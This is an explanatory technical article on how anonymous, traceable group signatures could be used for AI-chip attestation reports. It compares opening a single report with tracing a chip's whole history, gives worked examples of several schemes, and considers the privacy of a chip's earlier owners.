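# Opening one chip report versus tracing a chip's whole history

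## Anonymous chip reports and the two ways to identify a chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most AI chips in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). A chip report, which engineers usually call an attestation, is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, configuration, location or activity. The verifier is whoever receives and checks the report, such as a regulator, a treaty body, or a customer who wants proof of what hardware a rented machine uses.

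A verifier that collects these reports for months can learn a lot about the company running the chips, including things the company never meant to disclose. Cryptography can avoid this by letting each chip sign as an anonymous member of a large group, while an authority keeps a key that can lift the anonymity when there is cause. The authority can open a single report, which reveals the chip that signed it, or trace a chip, which identifies every report the chip has signed and, under some schemes, every report it will ever sign. Tracing a chip can therefore expose thousands of times as many reports as opening one.

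Anonymous reporting under an authority of this kind is still a proposal for AI chips. No manufacturer sells an AI chip that does it, and the reports AI chips produce today identify the chip or the cloud company that runs it. The cryptography is decades old, though, and engineers can learn from its use in other devices.

### How a verifier checks a report

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of the procedure. The chip creates a private key, which stays inside it, and a matching public key, which goes to anyone who needs to check a signature. When the chip measures something, such as how many clock cycles it has run or which firmware it has loaded, it signs the measurement with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody changed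 it on the way.

This leaves two weaknesses. First, an operator could record a good report on Monday, change the firmware, and send the old report again on Friday. To prevent this, the verifier first sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the chip signs it along with its measurements. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation, lists this as one of three ways to establish that a report is fresh. Second, a valid signature proves nothing if the verifier can't tell a real chip's public key from one generated on a laptop, so manufacturers certify their chips' keys. On NVIDIA's GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the verifier follows a chain of certificates up to the company's own root certificate, checks that they are all still valid, and only then compares the chip's measurements with a list of permitted values.

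Locating a chip also requires timing. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. A fast reply means the chip must be near, but a slow one proves little because whoever runs the machine can add delay. Using several landmarks narrows the region, though the position is still coarse. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests that located a recent NVIDIA B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and an older V100 only to within 298 km where the nearest honest landmark was farther away.

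In the ordinary version of these checks, the verifier relies on something unique to one chip, normally its key. This makes the report believable, but it also permanently ties the report to that chip.

### What the label gives away

The operator is the company or person running a chip at a given time. Suppose a cloud company operates 4,000 chips and each sends a signed report every day. The verifier can count the keys to get the size of the fleet and use location measurements to see which sites hold the chips. Activity measurements show timing. If most of the fleet goes from idle to steady full load on the same afternoon and stays there for weeks, the company has probably started training a large model. (O'Gara and colleagues list the number of chips and steady peak use among the signs of frontier-scale training.) A big new customer may also show up as a change in configuration or load. Any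 one report contains very little of this information, so the verifier gets it by sorting the reports by chip.

An honest verifier can do all of that by accident, and a leak from its files would give a competitor the same information. RFC Editor guidance adds that an attacker who knows a device runs weak firmware can target attacks better. A draft internet document, *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), considers the worse case of a malicious verifier that uses its right to demand reports to extract sensitive data.

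O'Gara and colleagues worry about trade secrets, government and military users, and leaks that would speed up competition between AI developers. They also bring up the Clipper chip, a telephone-encryption chip from the 1990s with a back door that let US agencies access voice messages once they had established their authority. It was not widely adopted because of objections to its privacy risks and technical weaknesses. The comparison counts against anonymous reporting, which also relies on a key in official hands. An opening key reveals less than the Clipper key did, since it exposes only which chip signed and not what people said, but a sceptical operator will still ask who holds it.

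### Group signatures and the opening authority

The operator wants a report that proves a genuine chip from some group signed it, and proves nothing else about the signer. A group signature does this. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Sun (2026), in *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access*, credit the idea to the cryptographers Chaum and van Heyst and list remote attestation among its practical uses.

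An issuer admits members to the group, and each member has its own private signing key. The group has one public key. A verifier who checks a signature against the group key learns that a member signed, but not which one. In the basic form, the verifier also can't tell whether two signatures came from the same member. The opening authority holds a separate key that lets it recover the signer's identity from a signature. For AI chips, the manufacturer would be the natural issuer, since it already certifies keys, and a regulator, court or treaty body could hold the opening key. One organisation can do both jobs, but if the manufacturer did, it could also identify its customers from their chips' signatures.

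Opening a report gives useful evidence against a chip's operator only if people can trust the result. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) lists the guarantees that a modern scheme should give. Nobody can produce a valid signature that the authority is unable to open, or one that opens to two different members. The authority must also supply a proof along with the name, so an outsider can check that it named the right chip. Avizheh and colleagues add protection against framing, which means even the group's manager cannot sign in a member's name.

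A group signature hides only the signer's identity, so a chip is anonymous only among the chips that could plausibly have sent the same report. If the report arrives from the operator's own network address, the verifier can identify the operator without an opening key. The report's contents can also identify the operator. A location measurement accurate to within 79 km does so if only one company has a data centre in that area, and an unusual firmware version would do the same in a small group.

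### How close AI chips are to this

Privacy-preserving verification is not very close to being ready for use in governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for overseeing AI on a scale from deployable now to speculative. It counts privacy-preserving verification among the things that international proposals assume but that don't yet exist at the quality governance would need.

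The best-known design for private reporting conceals the details of the work and does not depend on concealing which chip made each report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, that signs claims about the chip's use. Privacy comes from merging detailed claims across many devices into a vaguer one, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train.

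The most closely related work comes from performance engineering. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lets a chip designer learn how customers' GPUs behave in the field without learning whose GPU did what. Each GPU's host encrypts its measurements so that a middle server can add up everyone's numbers without reading them. The host also sends each batch over a fresh route through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so the server cannot connect two batches from the same user. The team tested the system on 32 GPUs and simulated 100,000, with an average slowdown of 0.045%, so anonymous telemetry from a large fleet seems practical. But users join voluntarily, the purpose is better chip design, and there is no opening authority that could identify a batch's sender for an official.

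Commercial practice favours reports that identify the chip. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced opt-in software that lets data-centre operators monitor their own GPUs. The software is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence, a service that keeps an inventory of the fleet and checks the chips' integrity by attestation. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, a bill to combat AI chip smuggling, would require a way to track chips' location by facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in mid-November that the bill was one of three being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, and that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, had heard from people at NVIDIA that the company could implement it. The industry's trade association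 had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, assesses the viability and cost of location checks. If such a rule passes, designers will have to decide whether to name the chip on every report or use an alternative, such as an anonymous scheme.

### One suspicious report from chip K

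To compare the alternatives, suppose a group has 10,000 chips, and each chip sends one report a day to each of three verifiers for 1,000 days. That makes 3,000 reports per chip and 30 million for the group. One of the chips, K, has one owner on days 1 to 600 and another on days 601 to 1,000. On day 800, K sends verifier 2 a report that looks suspicious. Verifier 2 doesn't know that it came from K.

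*Opening* starts from a report and identifies the chip that signed it. The authority applies its key to the report from day 800 and learns that K signed it. K's other 2,999 reports remain anonymous.

*Tracing* starts from a chip and leads to its reports. Once the authority knows that K is the suspect, it may want to see what else K has sent, and a full trace finds all 3,000 of K's reports. Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung pointed out in *Traceable Signatures* that plain group signatures offer no good way to do this, because the authority would have to open every report in the system to find K's. Here, that would also identify 9,999 innocent chips. Their solution is a secret value specific to K, which lets its holder recognise K's reports while other chips' reports stay anonymous.

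*Linking* means learning that two reports come from the same chip, possibly without learning which chip. A verifier that can link reports can build an anonymous history, such as that the same unknown chip reported on Monday, on Tuesday, and from a different region on Wednesday. Some schemes allow this deliberately, so that verifiers can spot misbehaviour without identifying anyone. However, Avizheh and colleagues note that opening one signature in a linkable scheme effectively identifies the signer of all the signatures linked to it. If verifier 2 can link everything K sends to it, opening the report of day 800 reveals that K sent all 1,000 reports, whereas if the reports were unlinkable, it would reveal only who sent that one.

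*Revocation* makes a chip's later reports invalid. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) describe it as disabling one member without affecting the others' ability to sign. An authority can in principle revoke a chip without identifying it or exposing its past reports, but whether those reports stay hidden depends on the method. One method that Kiayias and colleagues mention is to publish the secret value used to recognise K's signatures, so that every verifier can reject them. Every verifier can then also find K's old reports in its archive, so this method also amounts to a full public trace.

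The literature doesn't use "open" and "trace" consistently. Boneh and colleagues use "trace" for opening one signature, and *Nicknames for Group Signatures* uses "traceability" for the guarantee that opening always succeeds. A scheme described as traceable therefore may or may not let its authority collect a chip's whole history.

### Whose history it is

Tracing a chip's whole history can expose people other than the suspect, because a chip keeps the same key when its user changes. Owners sell chips, lease them, and rent them out by the hour, and Ansari notes that cloud companies already log chip-hours for billing. The physical fingerprint in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also stays with the chip. It identifies the individual piece of silicon in a rented machine, whoever is renting it. If K were a person, the past messages would all be that person's and a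 trace would expose only the suspect, so the choice between opening and tracing would matter less.

K's first owner was responsible for 1,800 of its 3,000 reports and sold the chip 200 days before anything suspicious happened. The suspect was responsible for the other 1,200, so a full trace discloses more about a bystander than about the suspect. Collateral exposure is what a revelation discloses about operators who are not under suspicion, such as the first owner here.

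How bad it gets depends on how far the trace reaches in time, and on how many verifiers' records it covers. Suppose the authority acts at the end of day 800:

| Reach of the trace | Reports at one verifier | Reports at all three | First owner's share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period, days 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Past only, days 1 to 800 | 800 | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Future only, days 801 to 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 0 |
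| Window, days 701 to 800 | 100 | 300 | 0 |

Restricting the trace to the past does not help the first owner, whose share of the reports rises from 60% to 75%. A window of 100 days excludes the first owner's reports but still shows the authority 300 reports around the event. The authority might well need some of these, because a single odd location measurement could be network trouble, but a run of them is much harder to explain that way. Limiting the number of verifiers reduces the total number of reports but does not change the proportions. At verifier 2, a trace of the whole period yields 1,000 reports, 600 of them the first owner's.

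Opening a report, even when it works perfectly, identifies only the chip. Finding the responsible company also requires a record of who owned K on day 800, and O'Gara and colleagues propose checking chips' public keys against an ownership record. If nobody updated that record after the sale, the authority will identify the right chip but go to the wrong owner. If the second owner is a cloud company, the suspicious work may have been a customer's, and only the company's own rental records would show which customer's.

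## Traceable signatures: a key that finds everything one member signed

Once the authority has opened the report of day 800, it will probably want to know what else chip K has signed. With an ordinary group signature, it would have to open all 30 million reports to find K's 3,000.

In January 2004, Kiayias and colleagues objected to the loss of privacy in such a search and also said that it scales badly, because the signatures may be spread over many places and only the group's manager can open them. Their remedy, the traceable signature, protects privacy by adding more ways to remove it. They admitted that this may sound paradoxical, but an authority that can search precisely for K has no good reason to open everyone else's reports.

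A traceable signature adds two things to a group signature: a tracing trapdoor, which is the secret value used to recognise a member's reports, and a way for any member to prove that it wrote a given signature. Later schemes mostly keep this design, so the 2004 construction is worth following step by step.

### What a chip receives when it joins

In the 2004 scheme, a single group manager admits members, opens signatures and releases trapdoors. All the arithmetic is modulo n, meaning that only the remainder after division by n counts. The manager multiplies two large primes to get n, keeps the primes secret, and publishes n along with the fixed numbers a, a0, b, g, h and y.

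K and the manager begin with a short protocol that gives K a random secret number x'. The manager sees only b^(x'), from which it can't recover x'. It then picks a random prime e and a random number x, and calculates the number A that satisfies

A^e = a0 · a^x · b^(x') (mod n)

To find A, the manager has to take an e-th root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that this is infeasible for anyone else, so that only the manager can issue certificates. K's certificate is the four numbers (A, e, x, x').

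When K joins, the manager records A, e and x, where x is K's tracing trapdoor. Only K knows x', so the manager can't sign in K's name.

### Seven tags in every report

For each report, K draws three new random numbers, r, k and k', and calculates seven tags:

| Tags | How K calculates them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | A · y^r and g^r | Opening |
| T3 | g^e · h^r | Tying the prime e into the proof of membership |
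| T4 and T5 | g^(xk) and g^k | Tracing |
| T6 and T7 | g^(x'k') and g^(k') | Claiming authorship |

K also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that K holds a valid certificate without revealing it. The proof also covers the tags, because otherwise K could put a random number in T4 and nobody could trace the report. Because r, k and k' change with each report, the tags in two of K's reports look unrelated.

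*Open* uses T1 and T2. The manager holds a secret number, here called z, for which y = g^z. Raising T2 to the power z gives g^(rz), which equals y^r, and dividing T1 by y^r leaves A. The manager looks up A in its joining records and finds K.

*Reveal* involves no calculation. The manager takes x from K's joining record and hands it to whoever will do the searching.

This person then applies a test called *Trace* to each report, checking whether T5^x = T4. The equation always holds for K's reports, because (g^k)^x = g^(xk).

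*Claim*, discussed later, uses T6 and T7. Kiayias and colleagues calculated that all of this adds only a constant overhead to the best group signature scheme of the time.

### The tracing test with small numbers

Suppose the modulus is 23, g = 2, and K's trapdoor is x = 7. Each value below is the remainder after dividing by 23. In one report K draws k = 3, so T5 = 2^3, which gives 8, and T4 = 2^21, which gives 12. In another report K draws k = 5, so T5 = 2^5, which gives 9, and T4 = 2^35, which gives 4. A different chip, with x = 4, also draws k = 5. Its T5 is also 9, but its T4 is 2^20, which gives 6.

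Someone who holds the number 7 raises each T5 to the seventh power and compares the result with T4:

| Report | T5 | T4 | T5^7 (mod 23) | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, with k = 3 | 8 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| K, with k = 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Other chip, with k = 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | No |

With a modulus as small as 23, anyone could find the 7 by trying every exponent. A real modulus has hundreds of digits, so there are too many exponents to try. To tell whether the pairs (8, 12) and (9, 4) come from the same chip, a verifier without x has to solve the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, so the scheme is anonymous only if that problem is hard.

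### Who does the searching

An agent who traces K still has to test all 30 million reports, but the tests reveal less than opening the reports would. A failed test shows only that K did not sign the report. If the signer could have been any of 10,000 chips, it could still be any of the other 9,999.

The search is also easy to divide. Kiayias and colleagues wanted the manager to give x to several agents, called clerks, who would search in parallel. In the running example, each of the three verifiers could test its own 10 million reports, so nobody would have to collect the archives in one place. A clerk can't use x to sign as K, because signing also requires x'.

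This gives the authority some control over how many verifiers' records a trace covers, since it can give x only to verifier 2. But x is just a number, so verifier 2 can pass it on to the other two, and the authority can't detect that or take x back.

The clerks must take the manager's word that x belongs to K. A dishonest manager could give them the trapdoor of a chip owned by a company it wants to know more about. In *Traceable Signature with Stepping Capabilities*, Blazy and Pointcheval fixed this by requiring every trapdoor to come with a proof that it belongs to the named member. The agents in their scheme also produce a proof for each match, so an outsider can check the result of a search.

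Another design keeps the trapdoor away from the verifiers. Libert and Yung, in *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model*, describe a variant by the cryptographer Chow in which a tracing agent uses the trapdoor to recompute the tags that identify the member's signatures. The agent sends this list to whoever holds the signatures, and they look for the same tags in their files. This makes the search more efficient. An agent who knew which tags belonged to which dates might also be able to narrow the search by sending only part of the list. However, anonymity is guaranteed only against an attacker who sees at most a fixed number of signatures from each honest member. That limit might be acceptable for chips that report on a schedule, since the designers would know roughly how many reports to allow for.

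### Why the trapdoor has no time limit

K gets x when it joins, and the zero-knowledge proof forces K to use the same x in every report it signs. The calculation doesn't use the date, so a clerk who receives x at the end of day 800 can search the archives for all of K's reports back to the first, including those from the first owner's time, and can then identify K's new reports as they arrive.

The manager could give K a new x by having it join again. If K had received a new certificate when it changed hands after day 600, the new x would match the second owner's 1,200 reports and none of the first owner's. The 2004 scheme would allow this, but it would protect the first owner only as long as nobody also asked the manager for the old x. The seller or buyer would also have to remember to have K rejoin.

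Blazy and Pointcheval handle time differently, by giving each signature an identifier that depends on the member's secret and one other input. If that input is the current period, all of a member's signatures from that period carry the same identifier, which changes in the next period. If each period lasts a day, anyone could see that K's three reports from day 800 came from one chip, but could not connect them with K's reports from day 801. This is called a list signature, and it allows only linking, because nobody can identify the signer from the identifier. Other designs instead limit the tracing trapdoor to a chosen period.

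### What the anonymity guarantee leaves out

Cryptographers usually define anonymity with a game whose rules show exactly whom a scheme protects. In the 2004 game, an attacker tries to tell chip K from another chip, L. It may first add its own chips to the group, see as many reports from honest chips as it likes, and collect trapdoors. A coin toss then selects K or L, and the attacker receives a report signed by that chip. It may gather more information before guessing which chip signed. The scheme is anonymous if no feasible attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time.

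The game is void if the attacker obtained the trapdoor of K or L before the challenge, and the attacker may not ask for either one afterwards. Otherwise, it could use K's trapdoor to tell which of the two signed with a single test.

The ban on asking afterwards matters most for the first owner. Because of it, the definition doesn't cover a report that K signed while its trapdoor was secret if the trapdoor comes out later. The scheme therefore lacks backward unlinkability, the property that old reports stay anonymous after a revocation. The first owner's reports were signed by K, so they lose the guarantee even though the first owner did nothing wrong. The guarantee still covers chips whose trapdoors are secret. A clerk who holds the trapdoors of K and 5,000 other chips is no closer to telling the remaining 4,999 apart.

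An operator might also object that the attacker in the game never sees the result of an opening. Kiayias and colleagues justified this by treating opening as internal to the manager's office, but some results will become public if the authority takes operators to court. Libert and Yung offer a stronger version of their scheme for applications where that could happen.

The other is that the attacker never has the manager's keys, so the definition assumes the manager is honest. But the manager holds every member's x and can trace any of them without telling anyone. In the scheme by Blazy and Pointcheval, the manager and the opener are separate. A joining member encrypts its trapdoor so that only the opener can read it, and the manager certifies the member without learning the trapdoor. The scheme remains anonymous even in a game that gives the attacker the manager's key. For AI chips, a manufacturer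 could admit chips to the group without being able to trace them afterwards, while a regulator or treaty body held the opening key.

The 2004 definition also includes the usual guarantees that every signature can be opened and that nobody can be framed, and it extends both to tracing. The manager cannot frame a member because x' is secret.

### An opener can trace by brute force

The 2004 scheme makes it unnecessary to open every report to trace K, but someone with the opening key still can. Opening all 30 million reports and sorting them by signer would give them K's 3,000 reports and the full history of every other chip. They don't need the joining records for the sorting, because opening a report yields A, which is the same in all of K's reports. They need the records only to identify which chip signed each group of reports.

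Tracing trapdoors can also be used to open a signature, by trying every member's trapdoor on it, as Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Traceable Signatures from Lattices*. With 10,000 chips in the group, this takes at most 10,000 tests. An office that is allowed only to trace, but has all the trapdoors, can therefore open any report.

So if a treaty allows an inspector to open single reports but not to trace chips, the mathematics of a traceable signature won't enforce that limit. The treaty would need rules, such as a separate approval for each opening and a log kept by someone other than the inspector. Abuse would be easy to spot in an accurate log, which would show millions of openings where there should be one. Some schemes also limit which reports an opener is able to open.

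### Claiming a report, and denying one

A chip may need to identify itself, for example when an operator wants to show a customer that a particular clean report came from its machine. To claim a report, K proves that it knows the number x' that turns T7 into T6, without disclosing x'. K's other reports stay anonymous.

K needs only its certificate and the report to prove that it signed the report. In group signature schemes from before 2004, a member had to store the random numbers used in each signature to be able to claim it later. K can also direct the proof at one recipient, who then can't use it to convince anyone else.

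Libert and Yung had to take more care because, in their mathematical setting, anyone can rework a valid proof so that it looks new. A dishonest member might copy K's claim, alter its appearance and present the report as its own. They prevent this by tying every claim to a public key that the member registered beforehand.

Blazy and Pointcheval added a way to prove that a member did not sign something. An operator suspected over the report of day 800 could clear its chip of that one report without waiting for the authority to open it. This helps innocent operators, but it also lets others find K without an opening key. If the operators of the other 9,999 chips all prove that their chips did not sign the report, only K is left. A regulator or a large customer could ask every operator for this proof and treat failure to provide it as an admission. A reporting system with this feature would need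 a rule about who may demand such proofs.

Neither proof is much help to K's first owner, because both depend on a key that stays inside the chip, and the chip now belongs to someone else. Only the second owner can claim or deny reports from before the sale.

### Shorter proofs and quantum computers

The security proof of the 2004 scheme treats the output of a hash function, which scrambles data into a number of fixed length, as if it were perfectly random. Cryptographers call this the random oracle model, and schemes proven secure this way sometimes have problems when they use a real hash function. Libert and Yung built the first traceable signature scheme that doesn't need the assumption. A signature takes up less than 2.6 kB, or at most 3 kB in the version with stronger anonymity. At 3 kB each, the signatures on all 30 million reports would take up 90 GB, less than an ordinary laptop can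 store. Blazy and Pointcheval's scheme also avoids random oracles and is, by their own comparison, at least twice as efficient.

Quantum computers are a more serious long-term problem. A sufficiently large one could compute discrete logarithms, which in the 2004 scheme is enough to recover x from the T4 and T5 of a single report. A verifier that had kept its archive could then sort all the reports by chip, years later and without the manager's help. Reports about AI chips might stay commercially or militarily sensitive for a long time, so the scheme's reliance on discrete logarithms is already a concern.

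Tran and colleagues therefore built a traceable signature on lattice problems, which researchers expect to resist quantum computers. They also found a critical flaw in a lattice scheme that others had published in 2020. That scheme calculates the tracing tag only from the member's secret, so the tag is the same in every signature a member makes. Anyone could then sort the 30 million reports into 10,000 histories without a trapdoor, and opening one of K's reports would identify the signer of all 3,000.

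Their own tag changes with every signature. It has the form t = M·x + e (mod q), where x is now a list of secret numbers, M is a new table of numbers the signer generates for each signature, and e is a set of small random errors. An agent with x subtracts M·x from t and checks whether only small errors remain.

For example, one row of such a calculation might use q = 23, the secret x = (3, 5) and the row (4, 9). Then 4·3 + 9·5 = 57, which leaves 11 modulo 23, and adding an error of 1 makes the tag 12. An agent with the right x subtracts 11 from the tag and gets 1, which is small. An agent with the wrong secret (7, 2) calculates 4·7 + 9·2 = 46, which leaves 0, and subtracting that gives 12, about as far from zero as a number can be modulo 23. A wrong secret will sometimes pass on one row by luck, so a real tag has many rows and all of them must pass.

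Resistance to quantum computers makes signatures much larger. Tran and colleagues estimate that theirs grow a little faster than the cube of the security parameter, the number that sets how hard the scheme is to break. They report that the best lattice-based group signatures without tracing need a few hundred kilobytes in a group of about a million members. At 300 kB each, the 30 million signatures in the running example would take 9 TB. A regulator could easily store that, but signatures of this size might be hard for a tiny security processor to handle.

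### Lacan: one violation exposes the other sessions

Kiayias and colleagues ended their paper with a general method for adding accountability to an anonymous network by requiring every sender to join a traceable signature group and rejecting any message without a valid signature. *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026) develops a protocol of this kind in detail and shows what happens when a design bundles opening with tracing.

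In Lacan, a sender reaches a receiver through a chain of relays that conceal who is talking to whom. The receiver publishes a contract, a rule that a computer can apply to any message, such as a ban on certain words. At the start of a session, the sender signs the session's key and the current time with a traceable signature. The receiver checks the signature but can't tell who made it. One signature covers the whole session because signing every packet would be slow.

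If a message breaks the contract, the receiver sends it to a trusted authority along with the session's records. (The paper calls this authority the verifier, but it does the job of the opening authority here.) The authority confirms the violation, then traces the path back, checking with each relay whether it forwarded the packet. It also opens the signature. If most of the relays confirm and the path leads back to the signer, the authority gives the receiver the sender's name and trapdoor. The receiver keeps the trapdoor, tests every new session against it, and turns that sender away.

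The trapdoor's stated purpose is to keep an offender out in future, but it also works on old sessions. The receiver keeps the signature from each session, so it can find the ones that the sender opened before doing anything wrong. Takada and colleagues promise that sessions can't be linked unless the sender has violated a contract, so a single violation removes that protection from earlier sessions too.

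This may be a fair penalty for a person using a network, but it works out badly for a chip with two owners. Suppose verifier 2 reports K's message of day 800 and receives K's trapdoor. At the end of that day, it can identify all 800 of K's reports in its archive, including 600 for which the first owner was responsible. It could also share the trapdoor with the other two verifiers, who would find another 1,600. Verifier 2 needed only K's name to pursue the violation and, if it wanted to block the chip, a way to recognise K's later reports.

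Lacan does put useful limits on when an opening can happen. The sender's signature includes the time, so a receiver can't tighten the contract afterwards and accuse someone under the new terms. The contract must also be precise enough for a computer to apply, such as a rule that a chip's measured location must lie within a certain country. A rule against reports that look suspicious would be too vague. The authors mention that the authority could use its own judgement instead, but that would make it harder to hold receivers responsible for false accusations.

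They also measured the computation required, using a 3072-bit modulus and an existing software library for group signatures. Setting up a session took the sender and the receiver about 100 million processor cycles each, or a twentieth of a second at two billion cycles per second, mostly because of the traceable signature. Handling a violation took the authority about the same number of cycles, not counting the time to apply the contract or wait for the relays to reply. Each node needed only about 10,000 cycles to process a data packet.

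At these speeds, the cryptography would hardly burden chips that send three reports a day. Even if testing one report for tracing took as long as setting up an entire session, a single processor core could search all 30 million reports in about 17 days, and the three verifiers could do it in six by dividing the work. A search for K would therefore take too little computation to deter anyone who has the trapdoor.

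Takada and colleagues suggest splitting the authority's power among several organisations, so that more than half of them must agree before anyone can identify a sender. They would replace the traceable signature with a group signature whose opening key is split among the organisations. They describe how the organisations would open a signature together, but not how they would issue a trapdoor. As described, the version with shared control can identify the chip behind a report, but has no key for finding everything else the chip has signed.

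## Signatures and pseudonyms that can be traced for a chosen period only

The trapdoor in the 2004 scheme matches every report that chip K signs because K puts the same secret number, x, into all of them. Tracing K for only a few weeks requires each report to contain something that depends on both K and the date, and someone who learns the secret for one date must not be able to work out the secrets for other dates. Most methods for this come from research on revocation, where verifiers need to recognise a member's later signatures in order to reject them. The same methods work for tracing because it also consists of recognising signatures.

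The methods divide the group's lifetime into periods, which can last from a second to a year. Each report includes its period, and the verifier checks that the period is current.

### A secret that runs forwards only

*Practical Forward Secure Group Signature Schemes* (Song, 2001) addresses the theft of a group member's signing key. Suppose a thief copies the key on day 795 and the group's manager finds out on day 800. The manager should be able to cancel everything signed with the key since day 795, including signatures that verifiers have already accepted. Song calls this retroactive public revocation. The member's signatures from before the theft should stay valid and anonymous. This is backward unlinkability, which the 2004 traceable signature lacks. Song's schemes were the first to offer both properties with signatures that don't get longer as the manager revokes more members.

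In one of these schemes, every member has a chain of prime numbers, one for each period. A one-way calculation turns each prime into the next, so anyone who knows K's prime for day 795 can calculate its primes for all later days, but not for earlier ones. When K signs a report, it picks a random number, raises it to the power of its prime for that day, and includes both the random number and the result. It also proves in zero knowledge that it used the right prime. Nymble, an anonymous blocking system, also uses one-way chains.

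To revoke K from day 795, the manager publishes K's prime for that day. Verifiers calculate the later primes from it and repeat K's calculation on each report. If the result matches the one in the report, K signed that report. Reports from before day 795 remain anonymous to everyone except the manager, who can still open them.

A trace of this kind covers every period from its start onward. Song also sketched a way to give it an end, by putting the primes at the bottom of a tree in which anyone who knows a value can calculate everything below it and nothing else. With daily periods and a tree that covers 1,024 days, the manager could trace K from day 795 to day 805 by releasing four values, which would cover days 795–796, 797–800, 801–804 and 805. The extra storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods.

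Song's signing keys also change every period, and members erase the old ones, so someone who breaks into K on day 800 and copies its key still can't tell which earlier reports K signed. This might matter a great deal to a chip's first owner, because the second owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

### One token for each period

In the scheme with the primes, the number of exponentiations a member performs at each key update is proportional to the total number of periods. Nakanishi and Funabiki objected to this in their 2005 paper, *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps*, and designed a scheme in which the member's work doesn't depend on the number of periods.

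It uses a pairing, a function e that combines two elements of a group in such a way that exponents multiply:

e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab)

The manager publishes a number g and a random value h_j for each period j. Chip i receives a secret number x_i and a certificate that ties x_i to the group. Its token for period j is

B_ij = h_j^(x_i)

To sign in period j, the chip draws a new random number δ and includes two values in the report:

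T3 = e(g^(x_i), h_j)^δ and T4 = g^δ

It also proves in zero knowledge that it used the h_j of the current period and the x_i from a valid certificate. Someone who holds the token then tests whether

T3 = e(T4, B_ij)

This holds for chip i's reports in period j, because e(g^δ, h_j^(x_i)) equals e(g, h_j)^(δ·x_i), and so does T3.

For a small example, write every value as a power of g and reduce exponents modulo 11. Let h be g^3 in this period and g^5 in the next. K has x = 7 and signs a report this period with δ = 4. Then T4 is g^4, and T3 is e(g, g) to the power 7·3·4 = 84, which leaves 7. The holder of a token multiplies its exponent by the 4 from T4 and compares the result with 7:

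| Token | Exponent of the token | Times 4 (mod 11) | Match with 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, this period | 3·7 = 21, which leaves 10 | 7 | Yes |
| K, next period | 5·7 = 35, which leaves 2 | 8 | No |
| Another chip with x = 2, this period | 3·2 = 6 | 2 | No |

With numbers this small, anyone can turn K's token for this period into the one for the next. The next h is the ninth power of the current one, since 3·9 = 27 leaves a remainder of 5, and raising K's token to the ninth power gives the next token, g^2. In a real group, finding that 9 means computing a discrete logarithm, which is infeasible if the h values are random. But someone who chose them as known powers of g and kept the exponents could find it easily. Calculating each h_j from a hash of the period's number would remove this risk.

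Anyone who holds tokens from two different periods can use the pairing to check whether they belong to the same chip, because e(h_j^x, h_k) equals e(h_j, h_k^x). In the example, both sides have the exponent 6. So if the authority gave a verifier one unnamed token in March and another in September, the verifier could tell whether both investigations concerned the same chip. A chip remains anonymous in any period for which the authority has not released its token.

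As with the 2004 trapdoors, the manager can open a report by trying every member's token for the report's period. The one-period limit restricts only the people who receive a token, because the manager knows every x_i and can calculate any chip's token for any period.

Anyone who extracts x_i from a chip can also calculate that chip's tokens for any period, because x_i never changes. If K's second owner extracted it, that company could recognise all 1,800 reports from the first owner's 600 days. The anonymity guarantee doesn't cover members whose secret keys an attacker has obtained. Song's older scheme protects the first owner better in this case.

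### Who needs a hidden past

Nakanishi and Funabiki improved on a scheme that Boneh and Shacham published in 2004. In that scheme, each member has a single token for life, so revoking a member links everything the member ever signed. Nakanishi and Funabiki accepted that this is useful when an authority needs to trace all the signatures of someone who broke the law, and mentioned traceable signatures as another way to do it. But they considered it undesirable in most cases, such as when a member leaves voluntarily or has a key stolen. Neither member has done anything to forfeit the anonymity of earlier signatures.

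They didn't count cases, so "most" is their judgement, but it seems fair for chips. An operator that sells a chip is much like a member who leaves, except that someone else keeps using the key. Chips also leave service because they fail or become obsolete, and nobody needs to read their old reports to stop accepting new ones from them.

The argument is weaker when the authority is investigating someone. If K's second owner did something forbidden on day 800, it may have begun preparing months earlier, and a trace that starts on day 800 would miss this. The natural starting point is the date of the sale, because the trace then covers the second owner's whole history and none of the first owner's. Tokens for periods let the authority start there if it knows when the sale took place.

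### Can the trace also stop?

When the manager revokes a member of the 2005 scheme, it releases tokens for the current period and every later one. Each token works on its own, so the manager could instead release tokens for only the periods it wants to trace. The chip's reports from before and after those periods would have to stay anonymous.

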